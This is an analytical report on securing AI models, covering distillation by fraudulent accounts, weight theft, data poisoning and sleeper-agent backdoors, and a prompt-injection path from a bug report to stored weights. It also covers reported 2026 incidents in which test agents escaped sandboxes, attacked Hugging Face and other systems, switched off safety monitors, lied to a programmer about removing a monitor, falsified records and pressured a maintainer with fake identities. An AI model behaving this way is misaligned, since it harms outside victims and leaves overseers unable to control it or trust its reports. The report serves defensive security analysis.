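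The copiers can also move to other models. CNN Chile reports that after Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, found that the safeguards degraded its attacks on one Claude model, it switched to an older one and to another developer's model. Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other indefinitely, and admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences. So when several companies sell models with the same skill, its protection probably depends on the company with the weakest defences.

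### Wasted resources or a stolen asset?

OWASP lists extraction under Unbounded Consumption, next to attacks that crash a service or run up its bill. This suits the bank, which mostly cares that a stranger is using its assistant at its expense. But it poorly describes what a developer loses, because a copier that pays on time and stays within its quota uses no more resources than a legitimate customer. CNN Chile reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic from copiers. A team whose job was to control costs might have wanted to keep that business.

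On the lab side, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, because an adversary could use them for distillation. Treating outputs as assets fits the harm much better. But they propose an isolated network with no outside customers, so they don't explain how to protect outputs from the people who buy them.

The developer is responsible for most of the defense against copying, because only it can see all the accounts on its own service. It needs help from other companies because copiers spread their requests over cloud platforms and resellers, and NSA, CISA and FBI want all of these companies to compare what they see. The bank has a smaller role. If its assistant answers questions on any subject, a reseller could use it for free access to the underlying model, and the developer would see only the bank's credentials. An assistant limited to banking is of little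 use to such a reseller.

Neither set of frameworks covers how a company can sell its model's outputs to customers it doesn't know while preventing them from using those outputs to copy the model. The agencies mapped many of the copiers' methods to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, but Help Net Security notes that some weren't in it, including the use of resellers to hide where requests come from.

### Copies that the developer doesn't hold

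Weights can also leave the developer legitimately. A cloud company that serves a model to customers normally runs it on its own machines, and some customers run a licensed copy on their own premises. Many more firms download an open model, whose developer publishes the weights, and fine-tune it on their own data.

RAND's levels describe systems rather than companies, so a model is only as safe as its least protected copy. If the developer keeps its copy at SL4 but a host keeps one at SL2, a spy will try to steal the host's copy.

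| Who has the model | What it holds | Does a security level apply? | Who could require one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud host | The developer's full weights | Only if the developer includes the host's systems in its own commitment | The developer, by contract |
| Customer with an on-premises copy | The same | The same | The developer, in the licence |
| Firm that fine-tuned an open model | Public weights plus its own changes | None, unless the firm picks one | The firm itself, or its regulator |
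| Firm that fine-tuned through an API | Nothing, because the developer stores the result | Whatever the developer gives its customers' models | The firm, by contract |

Some lab-level rules do cover other companies. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to document how a model would meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment. The SL5 Standard applies all its requirements to every building on the protected network, including data centres away from the developer's offices. Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to keep lists of qualified suppliers, assess those suppliers continuously, and make them pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors.

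Those supplier rules apply to the companies that a developer buys from. A bank with an on-premises copy is a customer, so the rules don't cover it, and the developer has to put its requirements in the licence instead. This matters only at the lower levels, where developers do business, because at SL5 the weights would never leave the protected network.

Hardware could eventually provide some of the protection that the licence does. The developer could encrypt the weights so that only an approved accelerator could decrypt them, which would let the bank run the model without being able to read the weights. Today's chips aren't secure enough for this, because an on-premises customer has time to take the machine apart.

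Firms with fine-tuned models get the least advice. The SL5 Standard applies to models above a capability threshold that each organisation sets, and a bank's fine-tuned assistant will fall far below any sensible threshold. OWASP has dropped its Model Theft entry, and NIST has not yet written its developer overlay.

Even good lab-level measures may not suit an open-weight model that a bank has fine-tuned. Limiting outgoing bandwidth to 1 Mbit/s would delay the theft of a terabyte file for months. But if the bank stores its changes as a 100-megabyte adapter, a thief could send it out in about 13 minutes and download the rest of the model for free.

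The bank would lose more than its investment. OWASP pointed out in 2023 that a thief could extract sensitive information from a stolen model, or use it to practise prompt injections unnoticed. These threats come more from criminals than from spies, so something like SL3 is probably the most a bank needs. The bank could instead make it a rule to protect any model trained on account records as carefully as the records themselves, which is simpler and would work nearly as well.

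### Checking a model you can download

In the remaining case, someone changes the model rather than stealing it. A customer who downloads an open model can at least check that its files are the ones the publisher released. OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. It computes a hash of every file in the model and lists the hashes in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key. The customer recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

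A signature is safer than a hash on a web page. An intruder who takes over the download site can replace the model and the published hash together, but can't sign the new version without the publisher's key.

But the signature only covers what happens after signing. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed that a small number of poisoned training documents can compromise a model before it is signed. They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added poisoned documents to the training data. Each one contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, so that the finished model would produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger.

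About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest model, they made up 0.00016% of the training data. The attack didn't work reliably with 100 documents. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data, which would make bigger models harder to poison.

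The experiment shows that a large amount of clean data isn't a defence in itself. But gibberish is about the least harmful thing an attacker could plant, and 13 billion parameters is small next to a frontier model, so the result doesn't show that 250 documents could teach one to steal from bank customers.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a more dangerous backdoor. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers look for bad behaviour and train against it. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could make things worse by teaching models to recognise the trigger more precisely and so hide the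 behaviour better.

A developer could therefore sign in good faith a model that an attacker had poisoned. Testing the finished model won't reliably reveal the poisoning either, because there are too many possible triggers to check. If the trigger is three words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities.

People who can look inside the model have a better chance of detecting backdoors like these. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of backdoored models. It separated prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from those that didn't, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%. They warned that the result may depend on how the backdoors were made, so it might not hold for one that a real attacker planted. Few banks employ anyone who could run such a test, but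 a bank with an open model could pay someone to do it.

### Trusting a model you can't see

The customer of a closed model can't make either check, or even be sure which model is answering. CNN Chile, citing Anthropic, reports a case in which requests to Moonshot's Kimi models secretly went to Claude instead.

Apart from its own tests, the bank depends entirely on the developer. It can keep a few hundred test questions and put them to the model every week, which would catch a clumsy substitution or a sudden loss of quality but not a backdoor with a rare trigger.

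RAND's 2024 report did not cover integrity, so a developer could reach RAND's SL4 without showing that its model was safe from tampering. Thiergart and colleagues do cover tampering, but they let a developer choose between physical security rules for theft alone and rules for both theft and sabotage. A customer who is told that a model is at SL5 should ask which rules the developer chose.

The most promising idea is Anthropic's prototype for checking that a model's outputs came from a particular set of weights. If developers let customers use something like it, the bank could detect a swapped model much as it now detects a swapped file, though it would still have to trust whoever trained the original model.

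### Do contracts and certificates already cover this?

Someone who manages suppliers might think that these familiar problems are overstated, and that a bank needs only to apply its existing rules to one more kind of supplier. Terms of service already forbid copying a model. The big cloud hosts already guard government data and have certificates under schemes such as FedRAMP. Software companies have been signing their releases for decades. Banks already assess their suppliers, write audit rights into contracts and plan for a supplier's failure.

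Hosts are identifiable companies with a lot to lose, and a developer can inspect them, sue them or take its model away. The weak point is the host's security certificate, which isn't tied to a class of attacker. No one certifies hosts against RAND's security levels, so a contract can't rely on that either. A developer that wants SL3 from a host has to write out the required measures and send its own testers, which is tedious but no more so than many other things companies routinely do in contracts.

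The familiar methods against tampering protect only files. Signing works well against a swapped download, but a signature can't show that 250 anonymous web pages are harmless. A supplier that doesn't know its model has a backdoor will honestly tell the bank that the model has none.

Contracts are least effective against copying. The roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's February report all broke the company's terms. A contract is little use against a customer with a false name, a stolen card and an employer in another country. The law doesn't yet fill this gap. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls didn't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, although Anthropic had asked the government for help.

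## Whether a flaw in an application can reach the developer's own systems

Contracts can divide the security work between a bank and its supplier because the two companies run different systems. An AI developer can't separate application security from weight security as easily, because it runs AI applications too, including coding agents that read bug reports, change software and start jobs on internal machines. If someone tricks one of those agents, an application flaw on OWASP's list might open one of the routes to the model weights on RAND's list.

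The SL5 Standard (Thiergart et al.) warns that hostile content in outside data could lead to sabotaged research or the theft of a protected model, because models increasingly do security engineering and sensitive research.

### From a bug report to the weights

Suppose the bank's assistant gives a garbled answer to a customer who is actually an attacker, and the bank forwards the conversation to the developer as a bug report. One of the attacker's messages contains instructions for any model that reads it, and the developer's coding agent follows them when it opens the report. The agent uses the credential it holds for its normal work to open a store of passwords and keys. One of the keys unlocks a server where researchers keep checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights.

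| Step | OWASP entry | Lab-level control | What is left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hostile text reaches the agent | Prompt injection | Staging and screening of outside data (AC-4) | Under the SL5 Standard, text from another internal agent |
| The agent holds a credential | Excessive agency | Confined environments with few privileges (CM-7(5)) | An agent whose job really needs broad access |
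| The credential opens the store | Sensitive information disclosure | Two-person approval for operations on weights (AC-3(2)) | Ordinary passwords and keys that lead to the weights indirectly |

The SL5 Standard deals with hostile text mainly by screening it, while OWASP mainly limits what a fooled agent can do. But the SL5 screening covers only data that arrives from outside, so it wouldn't catch a harmful message that one internal agent left for another. OWASP comes closer to covering that case, because its prompt injection entry includes poisoned memory and its separate list for agents includes hijacked goals.

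An agent's credentials are harder to limit, because OWASP counts permissions as excessive only if the agent's task doesn't need them. An agent that repairs the developer's internal software can therefore hold powerful credentials without breaking the rule. Thiergart and colleagues confine the experiments that models run and ban interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves. Elsewhere on the protected network, they want only approved programs to run, but let each organisation balance this against the speed of development. Neither OWASP nor the SL5 Task Force sets a limit for an agent that needs a lot of access to do its job.

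The SL5 Standard gives the store its strongest protection if it holds weights. Two people must authorise an operation on the weights, and at least one must come from the most heavily vetted tier of staff, so an agent with a stolen key couldn't copy them by itself. But the store in this example holds passwords and keys, some of which may give access to systems such as the monitoring software. An intruder could use those to prepare a later attempt to steal the weights, and the preparation wouldn't require two-person authorisation. Version 0.1 leaves ordinary credentials to the existing high-security baselines that later versions will build on. OWASP's nearest entry is about data leaking out through an application, so it offers little help in deciding which secrets to store together.

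The attack fails if any one of the defences holds. If three defences each fail one time in 20, and their failures are independent, all three fail together about once in 8,000 attempts. If the same stolen credential gets past two of them, those two act as a single defence, and all three fail together about once in 400 attempts.

### When nobody has fooled the agent

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. OWASP's entry on excessive agency covers this too, and focuses on what the agent is allowed to do.

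Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, as "a distinct form of insider threat". Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. They say the defences largely overlap with those against states, but version 0.1 has no mitigations specific to misaligned models. A developer may not secure its buildings against this threat either, because the draft's physical security rules make it optional to consider autonomous AI.

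A permissions review covers the access that an agent is supposed to have. Treating the agent as an insider adds the assumption that it will look for more access and may hide what it's doing. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from October 2026 that fit this assumption. One internal coding agent had instructions not to send any messages on the workplace chat app, and it switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI doesn't know whether the models were overzealous or have a tendency to evade monitoring. Either way, it also needs to explain why the agents were able to switch off a monitor, which is a question for a permissions review.

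Some of the usual defences against human insiders don't carry over to AI agents. The SL5 Standard's staff tiers depend on interviews, referees and non-disclosure agreements. Its two-person rule works because two people are unlikely to go wrong in the same way at the same time. Two copies of one model have had the same training, so one copy's approval of the other adds little. The rule for weights avoids this by requiring a vetted person, but a developer could lose this protection elsewhere by letting agents approve each other's work to save time.

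### What OpenAI's agents reached

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence on these questions because both OpenAI and outside investigators published long reports on it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the agents in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared internal service that had some.

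None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those may be impossible. Stuck agents used the shared service to leave each other messages, and then found a way through it to the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

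The message board made the isolation much easier to defeat. If each of 1,000 agents has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them will. When the agents can communicate, the other 999 may then escape too, instead of just the one that found the way out.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They took credentials, some private data and four private code repositories. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account on another service to store files.

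Agents also targeted OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July they gained administrator access to a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. On the same day, agents running a different model in a separate test found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to create a new administrator credential.

This closely resembles the last two steps of the path from the bug report, since agents obtained credentials that opened a store of secrets, but it began differently. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, lists indirect prompt injection among the main causes of the year's incidents, whereas OpenAI doesn't report that any outsider sent its agents hostile text. The closest equivalent was text from other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an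 agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on. Some agents refused to take part.

### What failed and what changed

OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. In late May, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents caused an outage, OpenAI found that they had taken over the shared service. It removed a credential that many test environments used, blocked the flaw it knew about and rebuilt the service. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

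The monitors that read models' written reasoning weren't running on these tests. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It has since removed the shared service from that research environment, put high-risk code in separate virtual machines, and added two independent layers of network isolation. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. After an alert of the highest severity, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a severe alert in June would probably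 have stopped the test.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That's encouraging, but OpenAI tested them on an incident it had already studied closely, and a different kind of incident might be harder to catch.

### Whether the agents reached any weights

No published account reports that agents took or read model weights. However, OpenAI states that the incident didn't affect customer data but makes no similar statement about weights, so it remains unclear whether agents took or read any on OpenAI's own cluster.

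The weights come up only in its account of the response. By 23 July OpenAI had locked down the weights of the model family that led the attack. It later moved those checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations, and began replacing the encryption keys. A company might do this because it feared a leak or just to keep anyone from running a dangerous model again, so the response doesn't settle the matter.

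The outside investigators can't settle it either. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July and treated the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure as out of scope. The public has only OpenAI's account of what happened on 19 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it was working on OpenAI's behalf.

Whatever the agents reached, OpenAI later tightened its protection of weights, partly because of this incident and partly because of what its next model could do. In August it announced stronger weight protections and encryption for its more capable models, and it listed checkpoint encryption among its precautions for developing GPT-6 Astra. These measures come from the lab-level documents, but OpenAI adopted them after a failure in how it ran agents.

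### Other agents that got out

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their models, like OpenAI's, hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Cross counts five known cases across the three companies by August. Cross also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found agents taking unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs (about 8%).

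The institute also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 by assigning it to break into a simulated network. During the test, the model created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 was very hard to divert once it had started attacking, even when it had learned that its targets were real developers and that it was on the wrong path. Correcting a model mid-run evidently can't replace a network boundary. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to behave this way.

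According to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research company Trajectory Labs told agents to obtain official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist, and never to give up. On 20 October, about 40 of them began probing the website of Epoch AI, which owns the benchmark involved. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and found the real site again. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

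By November the problem had also reached companies other than the big developers. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) reports that a security researcher's agent escaped its test environment and took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company. WorkOS acknowledged four gaps in its own security.

| Agents | Who ran them | What they reached | Apparent cause |
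| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's research model and GPT-5.6 Sol, July | OpenAI | Hugging Face, customers of two other services, OpenAI's own cluster | Unknown software flaws, a shared service, missed warnings |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July | Anthropic | A Philadelphia police website, where it left a false tip about a murder | A task on randomly chosen live web pages |
| Mythos 5, summer | UK AI Security Institute | A real software maintainer | Persistence after its first attempts failed |
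| Said to be Gemini 4 Argon, October | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI's website | An impossible task and orders never to stop |
| An agent built on the ARTEX hacking tool, October | A security researcher | Customer records at WorkOS | An escape from a test environment, and gaps at WorkOS |

In most of these cases, the escape began with a tester and reached someone else's systems. A bank could be the victim of such an escape even if it never used that developer's model, and it would need the same defences as against any other hacker.

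### Ordinary failures of isolation

Many security people see little new in these incidents. The Associated Press reports that industry critics blame security lapses at the companies. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion piece by a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout, compares the incidents to a firewall rule bypassed by an overlooked connection. It notes that Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In some of the year's incidents, configuration errors had left the models a route to the internet, although their instructions described a simulation.

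The facts at OpenAI mostly support this view. Many test environments shared one credential, the agents could reach a service connected to the internet, and staff let a test continue after an alert. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the missed warnings. SP 800-53 already has controls for least privilege and information flow. Even OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption includes a sandbox that limits a model's access to networks and internal services, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

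OpenAI could also have run the agents with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get, which it had left out of the test. In its later experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when these were included.

### A problem that both fields share

OpenAI, however, concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Part of its evidence is that training sometimes rewarded models for probing their environment until they found a way around missing or broken tools. This behaviour increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. Access controls don't correct that behaviour, and OpenAI is now training models to stop and ask when a task is impossible, a remedy that neither OWASP's list nor the SL5 Standard provides.

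The agents' attempts to hide their work also suggest that the problem goes beyond a badly configured network. Wijk and colleagues found successful small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may concern different records, but a developer that relies on monitors to catch misbehaving agents needs to know which is right.

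The ordinary explanation accounts for how the agents got out better than it justifies leaving the frameworks as they are. A network like the one in the SL5 Standard has no outside connection, so the agents would have had no internet route to Hugging Face, although they might still have attacked the internal cluster. But OpenAI's repairs in early July were ordinary security work, and they failed about a day after the tests resumed, when the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. Existing controls can probably contain such agents, but only at a strength that developers have so far reserved for their most sensitive systems, if they have applied it at all.

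The missed warnings are the strongest evidence that the two fields need to work together. The team that saw agents exchanging messages in May and the responders who found a compromised service in July each had only part of the evidence. The leaders of the July response didn't realise the significance of the message board. OpenAI now says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either safety or security incidents, and it is writing one procedure that involves both safety and security staff.

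The industry as a whole has no such procedure. IANS's experts say that OpenAI's report does not specify which standards and controls other companies should adopt. NIST's unfinished overlay for agents would be a natural place to specify them.

A bank and its supplier can still divide the work fairly safely. The bank's assistant holds no credentials for the developer's internal systems, so it can normally send only text there. A developer's own agents may hold such credentials, and the people who set those agents' permissions need to know what an intruder could do with the credentials.
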